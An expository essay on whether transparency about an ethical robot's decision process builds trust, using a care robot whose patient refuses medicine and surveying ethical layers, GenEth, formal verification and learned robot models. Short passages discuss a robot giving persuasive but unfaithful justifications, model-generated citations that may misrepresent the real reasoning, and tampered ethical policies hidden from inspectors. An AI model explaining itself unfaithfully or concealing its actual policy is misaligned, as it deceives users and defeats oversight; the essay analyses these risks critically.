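# Transparency, explanation and trust in the decisions of ethical robots

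## What do transparency, explanation and trust mean for an ethical robot?

An ethical robot is an autonomous robot that takes moral considerations into account when choosing its actions. An ordinary robot might compare its options by speed, cost or battery charge, while an ethical robot also considers factors such as the harm each option could do or whose wishes it would override. Machine ethics, the field that tries to build such robots, takes theories of right action from philosophy and tries to turn some part of a theory into a working program. Few people had done this when Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the field in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*.

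An ethical robot perceives a situation, weighs its options and the moral considerations, and then acts. Someone in the same room can see the situation and the action, but not the weighing in between. Transparency means giving honest information about that weighing to the people who need it. An explanation is narrower, because it answers a question about why the robot acted as it did or would act in a certain way. Trust differs from both because it is a state of the person, so engineers cannot build it into the robot.

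### A patient refuses her medicine

We use one example throughout. Dieter Vanderelst, a roboticist, and Jurgen Willems put a version of it to the public in Robohub's *Survey* (2016). Annie, an elderly woman, lives at home with a robot whose main duty is to keep her safe and well, which includes reminding her to take her medicine. One day she refuses to take it. Vanderelst and Willems asked people which responses they would permit from the robot, and how far their answers depended on what a missed dose would do to Annie's health.

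Suppose the robot can remind Annie later, notify a nurse, or accept her refusal. Reminding her later loses time, and after the third reminder it starts to look like nagging. Notifying the nurse tells another person something Annie may have wanted to keep private. Accepting the refusal respects her wishes but leaves her with whatever harm follows. The right option depends partly on facts (what the drug is for, how soon harm would set in, whether she understands the risk) and partly on how much weight her health should have against her privacy and autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems did not assume that people would agree about the weights. They reasoned that if the answers varied widely, users might need to do a lot of tuning before such robots were deployed.

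The case is plausible. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that derives its ethical principle from the judgments of professional ethicists. Its developers connected it to a simulated robot with six possible actions, including reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. According to Berlinger (2026), in *Building a Companion*, a talking home device called ElliQ already keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. These functions don't by themselves show that ElliQ weighs privacy against health, but they create situations in people's homes where the two may need to be weighed.

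### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The term "ethical robot" is very broad, and the usual way to narrow it is a classification that the philosopher James Moor first published in 2006. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do.

*Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* are designed in advance to behave ethically, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cockpit alarm that warns the pilot when the plane is too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks the account before paying out. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. *Full ethical agents* also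 make ethical judgments, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) as well. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

In Annie's flat, a pillbox with a beeping timer would be an ethical impact agent. A dispenser that locks after the daily dose would be an implicit ethical agent, because its designer guarded against overdoses in advance, so the machine doesn't need to reason about them. A robot that weighs her refusal against the likely harm of a missed dose, and so may decide differently for a heart drug than for a mild painkiller, is an explicit ethical agent. The nurse is a full ethical agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. A dispenser with fifty rules about refusals, for example, would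 be hard to classify.

Moor recommends the explicit ethical agent as the target for research, arguing that full ethical agency is too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agency is not ambitious enough. Explicit agents also matter here because they weigh moral reasons themselves, so it makes sense to ask whether people can see that weighing. The locking dispenser does no such weighing, so anyone who wants to know the moral reasons behind it has to ask its designer.

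Readers of Moor disagree about whether an explicit ethical agent must be able to justify its choices. Dennis and Fisher read his classification as requiring this. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, does not. His team had built a robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie", that simulates the consequences of its possible next actions and chooses among them by fixed rules for minimising harm. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he counts it as an explicit ethical agent although it cannot justify its decisions afterwards, and he requires that ability only of full ethical agents.

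Moor's wording gives Winfield some support, since Moor mentions the ability to offer justifications when he describes full ethical agents. But Moor also proposes testing an explicit ethical robot by asking it for its justifications. He thinks comparing its decisions with human ones would settle less, because humans so often disagree about ethics. The safest reading is probably that people may fairly expect justifications from an explicit ethical agent but shouldn't assume that it can supply them. Winfield's robot, for example, could weigh moral considerations but couldn't explain how it had weighed them.

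It is reasonable to expect an ethical robot to explain its decisions. People put up with a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, as Dennis and Fisher point out, but they are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't tell them why.

Suppose the robot notifies the nurse and Annie asks why. "You missed your two o'clock tablet" is an explanation. "Missing this tablet could put you in hospital, and preventing that matters more than your privacy" is also a justification, because it names the value that the action upheld. Either answer is a *faithful* explanation only if the reasons it gives actually produced the action. If the robot's program notifies the nurse after every second refusal, whatever the drug, the answer about the hospital is unfaithful, even if Annie finds it sensible. Moor's test is for *persuasive* justifications, and an unfaithful one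 can be very persuasive, so somebody needs information about the decision process itself to detect it.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency is meant to supply that information, and many people are asking for it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency appears in 73, more than any other principle. They also complain that the definitions are vague and inconsistent. Their paper describes a draft standard from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, that would let an assessor test how transparent an autonomous system is, which requires a definition the assessor can apply.

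Transparency, under the draft, means "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers" to someone with a stake in it, and the draft attaches conditions. The information must be honest. It must be relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. And it must come at a level of abstraction, and in a form, that means something to the person who receives it. (A stakeholder may be a user or a bystander, or else an expert such as an accident investigator, and the draft sets levels of transparency separately for each group.)

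The information may come from the designers, so the robot doesn't have to provide it itself. A good interactive manual counts, and so do records of the developers' decisions. The honesty condition excludes anything false or deceptive, so the unfaithful sentence about the hospital doesn't contribute to transparency, even if it leaves Annie feeling well informed. The condition about causes excludes the robot's serial number and a good deal of marketing. Engineers are most likely to overlook the last condition, that the recipient can use the information. Giving Annie the source code would provide honest information about causes, but she could do nothing with it, whereas the same file might be just what a safety certifier needs. A robot's transparency therefore depends on who receives the information.

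The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Winfield and colleagues treat it as the subset of transparency that is open to people without technical training. A plain answer to Annie's question makes the robot both more transparent and more explainable, whereas a timestamped log of sensor readings may make it more transparent to an investigator without making it more explainable. The draft's definition is narrower than common usage in AI research, where "explainable AI" covers methods for explaining a system's mechanisms and decisions to anyone, including experts.

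The two definitions don't fit together perfectly. One describes a transfer, which is an event, and the other a degree of access, which is a property of the system. Only the definition of transparency mentions honesty, so explainability has to inherit that condition by being a subset of transparency. Otherwise, a robot could score well on explainability by telling non-experts pleasant and accessible falsehoods. Winfield and colleagues also warn that giving an explanation doesn't necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent. For example, Annie may get a true answer about the nurse and still not know what the robot will do next week.

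The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, uses "transparent" in a different sense. One of its published principles of robotics holds that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users: "instead their machine nature should be transparent". Here, transparency means making it clear that the robot is a manufactured object. A robot can meet this principle without explaining its decisions. If it has a sticker on its chest reading "I am a machine", and Annie understands the sticker, she knows what the robot is but not why it contacted the nurse. A robot could also give her an accurate causal account of that decision but obscure its machine nature, by speaking in a voice so full of concern that she believes it is fond of her.

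The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, holds that transparency should let people understand the outcomes of a system's decisions and *challenge* them. The P7001 definition leaves out the ability to challenge, so Annie might receive a perfect account of why the robot notified the nurse and still have no way to object. But the P7001 definition is the most useful of these for examining whether transparency leads to trust, because it concerns the causes of the robot's actions and defines what would count as failing.

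### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on the expectation that a system will perform, whatever one's attitude to it. Annie relies on the robot once she stops keeping her own list of tablets. She may do so while disliking it, or because nobody offered her an alternative, much as employees use software at work from companies they distrust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reports that some writers think people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone in the way a person can. The usual reply is that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Whether that reply is good enough depends on one's account of trust.

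Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another agent because one expects it to be competent, well-disposed or both. In one definition that Duenser and Douglas quote, this willingness holds whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is essential to trust, so a daughter who watches the robot on camera all day and can overrule it at any moment has little need to trust it. The expectation can be of two kinds, and people often have one without the other. Annie has *performance trust* if she expects the right tablet at the right hour, and *moral trust* if she expects the robot to be sincere with her and to treat her decently. She could easily have performance trust while suspecting that everything she says goes straight to her insurer.

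Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Duenser and Douglas found that papers on AI often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which hides the cases where a person's trust doesn't match the system's trustworthiness. A person who trusts a system too much may use it where it isn't safe, and a person who trusts it too little may leave a helpful system unused. Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. If the robot handles painkillers well but misjudges heart drugs, a patient with calibrated trust lets it manage her painkillers and calls the nurse about her heart.

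Social trust is the public's trust in a class of robots and in those who make and oversee them, and it can conflict with one person's trust in one robot. The Robohub article cites a survey across 27 European countries in which more than half of respondents wanted a ban on robots in care, though some of them might have got on well with Annie's robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) argues that citizens need to judge which kinds of AI system they want in their lives at all, and that society should accept some collective responsibility for the ethics of, say, driverless cars if it is to have confidence in those ethics. It adds that the ethical theory easiest to implement may not be the one that society trusts most.

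### The claim that trust flows from transparency

The rest of this discussion tests a claim from the same paper, a position paper that nine philosophers and engineers wrote after a week-long seminar. It presents an argument, with no experiment to support it. Charisi and colleagues hold that important attributes "flow from transparency", and they name trust and accountability. They argue that it is "hard to trust a machine unless you have some understanding" of its behaviour and the reasons for it, and that without transparency it becomes very difficult to find out who is responsible when a machine misbehaves. They add in a footnote that transparency and accountability are not the same thing. That seems right, because a log might show beyond doubt that a faulty update made the robot ignore Annie's refusal, and still nobody might answer for the update.

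The reason they give for the link with trust is weaker than the claim it supports. If trust is hard without understanding, then understanding is close to a necessary condition for trust. But "flow" suggests that transparency is enough, or at least that trust tends to follow from it. Annie could learn that the robot gives her privacy almost no weight, and trust it less as a result. Understanding may not be necessary either. Passengers board aircraft without understanding how the autopilot works, and their confidence seems to rest on certification and a long safety record.

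Later writing often takes the link between transparency and trust for granted. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with some principle of AI ethics. In 108 of them the principle was transparency and explainability, and many of those assumed that it would "build trust". The available evidence was mixed. Explanations sometimes made users more willing to trust a system, but transparency sometimes had the opposite effect. Duenser and Douglas also report an argument that people who ask for transparency are asking for more control and less uncertainty, and that having these reduces their need for trust. On that view, transparency is mainly a way to cope where trust is missing.

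Some of the disagreement may come from ambiguity about whether transparency is supposed to increase trust or make it more accurate. Winfield and colleagues write that transparency "both builds and calibrates" a user's confidence, as if these went together. They do when the robot is better than its user expected, but if it is worse, honest information about its decisions ought to lower her trust. A manufacturer who measured success by how much patients trusted the product would record that as a failure.

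## What makes a robot's ethical decision process transparent?

Four parts of a robot's decision process can be open to inspection: the moral principles it applies, the factual assumptions it makes, the options it compares, and the rule it uses to combine these into a choice. If Annie objects to her robot notifying the nurse, her complaint could concern any of them. She may think her privacy should count for more. The robot may have mistaken her painkiller for a heart drug, or it may never have considered ringing her daughter. Or the only fault may be in how the program combined the principles, assumptions and options.

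An inspector can read a robot's principles and rules in its program or design documents before the robot acts. The facts and options are specific to each decision, so an inspector can check them afterwards only if the robot kept a record. Dennis and Fisher therefore count several practices as forms of "scrutability": reading the requirements that set out a robot's ethical rules, getting an explanation from the robot after a decision, and reconstructing the decision from a recorder after something goes wrong.

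### Annie's refusal, worked through

Suppose the robot has three principles, in strict order of priority: preventing serious harm, respecting a refusal, and protecting privacy. An option breaks the first principle if it carries more than a 1% risk of serious harm. Reminding Annie again or bringing in a nurse counts as going against her refusal. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Risk of serious harm | Prevent serious harm (limit 1%) | Respect refusal | Protect privacy |
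|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her later | 2% | broken | broken | kept |
| Notify the nurse | 0.1% | kept | broken | broken |
| Accept the refusal | 5% | broken | kept | kept |

Under the rule, the robot compares the options on the highest-ranked principle and uses lower-ranked ones only to settle ties. Reminding and accepting both break the harm principle, while notifying breaks only lower-ranked ones. So the robot notifies the nurse, and Annie's refusal and her privacy never affect the result.

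Changing only the rule can change the robot's decision, even if the principles keep their order of importance. Suppose each option receives 4 penalty points for breaking the harm principle, 3 for overriding the refusal and 2 for the loss of privacy, and the robot chooses the lowest total. Reminding then scores 7, notifying 5 and accepting 4, so the robot accepts the refusal and Annie runs the 5% risk. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its robot puts safety first, then the patient's wishes, then her privacy, and her family still couldn't predict which option it would choose.

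The limit matters as much as the order. If the order stays strict but the limit is 3%, reminding her later no longer breaks the harm principle. Reminding and notifying tie on respecting her refusal, and reminding does better on privacy, so the robot reminds her. It would also remind her if the limit stayed at 1% and it estimated the risk of waiting at 0.8%. The limit is a moral judgment, though it looks like a technical setting, while the 0.8% is a factual estimate. Someone who sees only the reminder can't tell whether it resulted from the higher limit or the lower risk estimate.

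### An ethical layer that simulates outcomes

An ethical layer is a separate component that checks or ranks a robot's candidate actions by moral criteria before the robot carries one out. Dennis and Fisher credit the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose "ethical governor" intercepted an autonomous weapon's commands and vetoed any that broke the laws of war. A veto cannot prevent harm that results from inaction. For example, if a person is walking towards a hazard while the robot is doing an unrelated task, there may be no bad command to block.

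Winfield's team in Bristol dealt with this by adding a simulator. Early versions, including the "ethical zombie", scored each predicted outcome on several measures (how close the human would come to danger, for instance) and combined the scores in a weighted sum. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, abandoned the sum because it made decisions hard for people to understand and hard to verify. Their layer keeps the measures separate, and it works like this:

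1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes some tasks, which in the experiments are places to walk to.
2. A simulation module predicts where the robot and the human would end up under each task, and reports how far each would be from danger and how far the robot would be from its objective.
3. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the human's path, and the simulator scores those as well.
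4. A decision module compares the tasks in pairs and passes on the best one.
5. An *ethical black box*, a recorder loosely modelled on an aircraft's, stores the positions, the options, their scores, the robot's beliefs and the rules it applied, all with time stamps.

The whole cycle runs about once a second. The principles were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety. The team regarded these laws as a familiar test case rather than a workable code of ethics.

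Let d(a) be the human's predicted distance from danger under task a, and let θ be a threshold distance. Task a ranks above task b on human safety if d(a) > d(b) and d(b) < θ. When both distances exceed θ, both tasks are safe enough and they tie, so the module compares how well they carry out a human's order. If they tie there too, it compares the robot's own distance from danger. Two minor rules, about walking distance and waiting time, break any remaining ties. Bremner and colleagues point out that the robot's ethics depend partly on the thresholds, since a high threshold for its own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself.

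The team tested the layer on two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with one robot standing in for a human. One object in the arena counted as dangerous and another as safe. When the "human" stood still, the ethical robot avoided the dangerous object if going there was only its own goal, but walked up to it if ordered to. When the "human" set off towards the dangerous object, the robot ignored its order and moved to intercept. The log records that three of the robot's five options would have let the "human" come within the threshold of 1.5 metres, and that the robot chose whichever of the other two kept it further from danger itself. Each published result comes from a single trial, which the team describes as representative of several.

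In this layer, an investigator can read the principles and the rule in the program, and the beliefs and options in the log, although turning the log into an answer for Annie takes further work. The log doesn't show the assumptions inside the simulator. One is that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous, so the robot can't distinguish someone who knowingly walks towards a hazard from someone who has wandered off course. This is harmless in the arena, but it matters a good deal for Annie, who may fully understand what a missed dose would do to her. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to someone's autonomy at all, or that it could capture the privacy risks among a handful of relatives and health workers.

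### An agent that picks the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, put the ethics into the program that makes the robot's high-level decisions. The program is a *belief-desire-intention agent*. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Explicit rules of the form "if I believe this and want that, do the following" connect them. (Bremner's decision module borrows the same style of programming, which is what makes its log readable.)

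The agent treats normal operation as ethical by default, because testing or verification has already addressed it. Ethical reasoning starts when something unexpected happens and a separate planning system has to propose new courses of action. Each plan is labelled with the principles it would violate. In the unmanned aircraft case study, these labels covered the kinds of collision a plan might cause and breaches of the Rules of the Air. An *ethical policy* ranks the principles, and the agent selects the least unethical plan under that ranking. The ranking can vary with context, unlike the fixed order in the Asimov layer.

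The agent exposes its principles and its rule very clearly, along with the plans it compared, but it is less transparent about the facts. Charisi and colleagues explain that the agent relies on external entities to identify which principles a plan would violate. Its reasoning starts from labels such as "collides with an aircraft" and does not include how those labels were assigned.

Labels can also be too coarse. Suppose the nurse is busy until evening, so notifying her now carries a 1.5% risk. Every option then breaks Annie's harm principle. An agent given only the label "breaks the harm principle" for all three options would find a tie, move down to Annie's refusal, and accept it, which is the most dangerous option at 5%. Bremner's comparison would still favor notifying the nurse, because it uses the size of the risk even when every option exceeds the limit. Designers of a label-based agent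 can get the same result by splitting the principle, for instance by ranking "no risk above 1.8%" over "no risk above 1%", since only notifying the nurse stays within 1.8%. The aircraft agent already has a similar split, since it treats collisions with people and with aircraft separately. But someone has to notice that the split is needed, and they may not, even if the policy is perfectly readable.

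### GenEth: a readable principle learned from verdicts

In both designs, a programmer sets the order of the principles. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started instead from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. Each case in their program, GenEth, pairs two actions and records which one is more ethical. Integers describe how much each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, with negative values where a feature is absent.

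GenEth finds its principle by *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules. The learning program receives positive and negative examples and some background knowledge, and searches for rules that cover the positive examples but not the negative ones. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends the method for ethics because it can generalise from a small number of cases and because people can read and adjust the result. The paper mentions a forerunner of GenEth called EthEl, whose main purpose was to remind a patient to take her medication.

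To apply the principle to two actions, GenEth subtracts one action's score from the other's on every feature, which gives a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Inequalities divide that space into regions, and the region containing the point determines which action is preferable. Suppose again, with invented scores, that notifying the nurse gets +2 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while accepting Annie's refusal gets −2 and +2. Notifying is then 4 points ahead on harm and 3 behind on autonomy. If, under the learned principle, an action is preferable when it leads by at least 3 on harm and trails by no more than 3 on autonomy, GenEth prefers notifying. It can justify the choice by stating how the two actions compared and citing the part of the principle that applied.

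So GenEth exposes its principles and its choice rule together, because the learned inequalities contain both, and it exposes the options with their scores. Bremner and colleagues take it as evidence that a machine can learn its ethics without losing transparency. (A robot whose behaviour comes from a neural network has no list of inequalities to read, which makes the problem much harder.)

The principle can't show why notifying deserves −1 for autonomy rather than −2, because the scores are inputs. A reader can see that the boundary is at 3, but it is there because it fits the ethicists' verdicts, and the inequality doesn't contain their reasons for those verdicts. To learn the reasons, a reader would have to go back to the cases or ask the ethicists.

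Even readable rules may be hard for some people to follow. The principle for the simulated care robot covers eight ethical features and divides the space into 13 regions. Dyoub and colleagues hold that people easily comprehend logical rules. That is probably true of a specialist who has an afternoon to study the 13 regions, but Annie would need somebody to pick out the one that applied to her.

### Readable rules, opaque perception

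All three designs begin their ethical reasoning after something else has represented the world as clear statements or numbers. Dennis and Fisher call that earlier stage *evidential reasoning*, and found that the case studies mostly avoided it, either by using very simple mechanisms or by supplying the answers in advance. Arkin's group acknowledged that its governor assumed accurate recognition of targets despite "the fog of war". In the Bristol arena, four overhead cameras tracked the robots, and the experimenters decided which object was dangerous.

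The robot has much less help in a home. Suppose Annie says "not now, love". A speech system has to classify this as a refusal or a request to wait an hour, and if the system is a neural network, the log may contain only the result: *Annie has refused*. An investigator can trace every step from that belief to the robot's call to the nurse, but may never learn why the robot believed she had refused.

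Charisi and colleagues describe a related difficulty that would remain even with perfect sensors. A programmer can turn continuous sensor readings into yes-or-no statements in many ways, and can implement an abstract term like "harm" only by choosing one narrow interpretation. In the arena, harm means being within a certain distance of an object. Anyone who reads "the robot prevents harm" in a specification without looking up how it defines harm will overestimate what the robot can do.

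Dennis and Fisher propose to keep the two stages visibly separate. In their architecture, a central *ethical arbiter* holds the principles and the choice rule, and a set of specialised reasoners supplies the evidence, perhaps one for safety and another for privacy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. An investigator can also see which component produced the statement "Annie has refused", and so where to look next, although an opaque speech recogniser remains opaque. Dennis and Fisher say that the architecture solves none of the problems by itself.

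### What formal verification proves

Another advantage of an explicit rule is that engineers can sometimes prove things about it. *Formal verification* means checking mathematically whether a system satisfies a property stated in a formal logic. The work on ethical robots mostly uses *model checking*, in which a program called a model checker tests the property in every state the system can reach. This is stronger than ordinary testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

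Dennis and colleagues proved that the 2016 agent always executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", so if it picks a plan that violates a principle, the other plans were worse under the policy. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a guide to verification techniques, describes this as an advance on methods that sort actions into ethical and unethical, because it covers situations where every option is bad. But the proof takes the agent's beliefs as given. If the planner wrongly labels a plan as harmless, the agent will choose it and the theorem will still hold.

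Bremner and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much computation such a proof requires. Their checker supplied the decision module with every combination of beliefs and comparison results, and tested whether its choice obeyed each of Asimov's laws. One property, roughly, was that the robot never chooses a task when another would keep the human significantly further from danger. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took under a minute to check. With three tasks, there were far more combinations, and the team stopped the run after a week.

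To complete the check, Bremner and colleagues had to add assumptions, mainly that the comparisons are consistent, so that if one task is safer than a second, and the second is safer than a third, the first is also safer than the third. Even then, the model had 1.7 million states, and checking each law took between 64 and 77 hours. In a supplement, they derive the consistency of the comparisons from simple facts about distance. This is convincing for robots in an arena but would be less convincing for comparisons of privacy or dignity, which can't be measured as distance can.

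Three tasks were considered enough for the published check because the planner adds three when it steps in. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five options, three from the planner and two from the controller. The rule compares options in pairs, so it would be surprising if it failed with five, but the check doesn't cover that case.

The checker examined a model of part of the robot's decision module, not the actual program. The team's software translated the code into this model because the module was written in Python, a general-purpose language without an official formal semantics. Agents written in some specialised languages, such as *Gwendolen*, do not need this translation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the same checker can directly examine the code that a *Gwendolen* agent will run.

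A model can differ greatly from the robot it represents. An earlier paper, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), verified a version of Winfield's robot in a simplified world, a five-by-five grid. The probabilities calculated from that grid were very different from the results of the physical experiments. The paper also acknowledges that its language for ethical priorities is too simple for cases where privacy competes with reporting in the home, and Annie's is such a case.

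*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always comply with a given non-trivial set of duties. Model checking can still work because it covers only a single component with a finite number of states. The theorem is a reason to doubt any claim to have verified the ethics of a whole robot operating in an open world.

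Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns a proof's assumptions into a monitor, which runs alongside the robot and detects when they don't hold in the real world. Annie's robot could then at least report that it was operating outside its verified conditions. Researchers are also extending the range of properties they can check. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes recent work by Priya and Rao on ethical requirements that apply to behaviour over time, and by Ghosh and Smith on changing environments and groups of agents, with a drone as their example.

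A proof is a kind of transparency, since it gives a certifier accurate information about why the robot behaves as it does, but it gives Annie very little. Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified ethical behaviour isn't enough to justify trust unless the machine can also explain its decisions. *An Abstract Architecture* suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language, mainly so that people without formal training can check whether the engineers proved the right properties. This seems a sensible use of the proofs, because a model checker can also confirm that a robot follows a bad policy.

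### The "dark side" of ethical robots

Another worry is that building ethics into a robot explicitly leaves them open to misuse. In laboratory experiments for *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found that the abilities a robot needs to behave ethically can easily serve unethical ends.

They considered requiring a robot to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and to stop working if the check failed. They thought this technical remedy was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They mainly argued that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by law, because robots are tools and people are always responsible for what robots do.

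The Andersons, who built GenEth, take a similar view of responsibility. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, where machine ethicists answer broader objections to their field, they write that the humans who designed and built a machine should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. They would also keep a human in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Winfield is more cautious in the same paper. He values ethical robots as a scientific experiment to find out what moral behaviour requires, but remains sceptical about the wisdom of using them in the real world.

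Another possible reply, though only partly convincing, is that the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict, so leaving out the ethics wouldn't remove it. Bremner and colleagues list robots that simulate themselves and their surroundings to navigate or play football, with no ethical purpose. But by their account those earlier robots did not simulate human beings, and a manipulator would need a model of what a person wants and how she will react.

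An explicit policy does make tampering easier to detect. If someone changed the ranking in Annie's robot so that her safety came last, an inspector could find the change by reading the policy. This would be far harder if the priorities were spread through a neural network. But the inspector has to see the policy the robot is actually running, and a manufacturer who made the change deliberately would have a strong reason to show the inspector a different one.

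## Can a robot controlled by a learned model be transparent about its ethics?

An inspector can read the moral rules of the robots described so far, because a programmer wrote them or, in GenEth's case, a learning program produced them as explicit inequalities. Google DeepMind and other developers now build general-purpose robots controlled by large neural networks. The behaviour of these robots depends on a vast set of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules. Some of the networks write out reasoning in plain English before the robot moves, but this gives Annie the information she would want only if the reasoning has something to do with why the robot acted.

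### From camera image to movement

The central component is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces motor commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one small enough to run on the robot itself. This model takes text, images and readings of the robot's own position and outputs only numbers that specify movements, so it produces no reasoning for anyone to inspect.

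Larger systems add a planner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models that work together. If a user asks for a suitcase packed for London, the planning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the action model instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks each instruction into steps of a few seconds, and it can write down smaller ones ("move the gripper to the left") before it acts. It adds this text to its own input, so the text can influence the movement that follows. In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next line of text was about picking the bottle up with the left hand.

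The latest version, Gemini Robotics 2, keeps this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that this version can control an entire humanoid, and that its planner handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the planner calls the action model as a tool and can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

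If Annie's robot worked this way, the planner would process her refusal and choose between reminding her, notifying the nurse and accepting her decision. The action model would only carry out the choice. (Nobody should build her robot on this particular planner yet. Its documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses and lists healthcare among them.)

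*Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents the robot's written reasoning as a form of transparency, claiming that people can use it to predict the robot's next steps and that this improves trust and safety. The paper measures how much the reasoning helps robots make progress on multi-step tasks, but offers only "qualitative evidence" that it improves interpretability and trust. This is weak support, because text can predict a movement without giving the reason for it. For example, "Pick up the phone" would let Annie predict that the robot will pick up the phone, but it wouldn't tell her why the robot was calling the nurse.

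### Training data, constitutions and safety checks

Some moral considerations enter through training. Google DeepMind filters the training data of its on-device model for safety. The planner in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* builds on versions of Gemini that follow policies against such things as hate speech and revealing personal information. This may help protect Annie's privacy, but an inspector couldn't look inside the network and find how much weight her privacy has relative to her health.

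A *robot constitution* puts some of the ethics back into words. It is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated such rules from imagined accidents instead of writing them by hand:

1. They started with a photograph from a real home or office.
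2. A language model proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change.
3. The language model wrote several contexts for the new image, with desirable and undesirable instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot, but it isn't for a robot butler clearing the dining table.
4. The model also wrote rules to prevent the undesirable actions, for example that the robot must never point a running chainsaw at a living being.

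Another program merged the rules and left out those that overlapped or conflicted. To refine a rule, a language model generated a situation in which the rule gave a bad result, proposed an amendment, and repeated this until it found no more such situations. When the team applied this to Asimov's First Law, the model produced the example of life-saving surgery, which a robot that may never injure a human would have to refuse. The amended rule required the robot to minimise harm instead.

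Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which combines the edited images with scenarios based on American hospital injury reports and some ethical dilemmas. They asked a model whether an instruction violated the constitution or, when no constitution was given, whether the instruction was undesirable in its context. The score is the share of the model's verdicts that agree with human labels. A generated constitution scored highest, at 84.3%, ahead of human-written constitutions and no constitution. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

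Even the best setup's answers differed from people's about one time in six. The full collection contains nearly three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels. The benchmark tests whether a model can judge a described action, which is easier than controlling a robot that has to detect the problem itself.

People can read a constitution but may still be unable to predict what the robot will do. One generated constitution has 18 rules, including that the robot should always prioritise human safety and well-being, report concerns to the appropriate personnel, respect privacy, and obtain consent before performing any action. The first two of these seem to favour notifying Annie's nurse, and the other two count against it. "Always prioritise" suggests that safety takes precedence, but the constitution sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a missed painkiller may count as much as a missed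 heart drug. People can therefore read the robot's principles, but the rule for combining them is inside the network.

The team also had models give a reason for each verdict and cite the relevant part of the constitution. These citations would help Annie's family see which rule to question. But the same network generates the verdict and the citation, so the citation could also misrepresent how the model reached the verdict. Sermanet and colleagues don't advocate a universal constitution, and they want people to review and edit any constitution before using it.

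The remaining option is to put ethics in separate safety checks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Hansen and Xu report that the new planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

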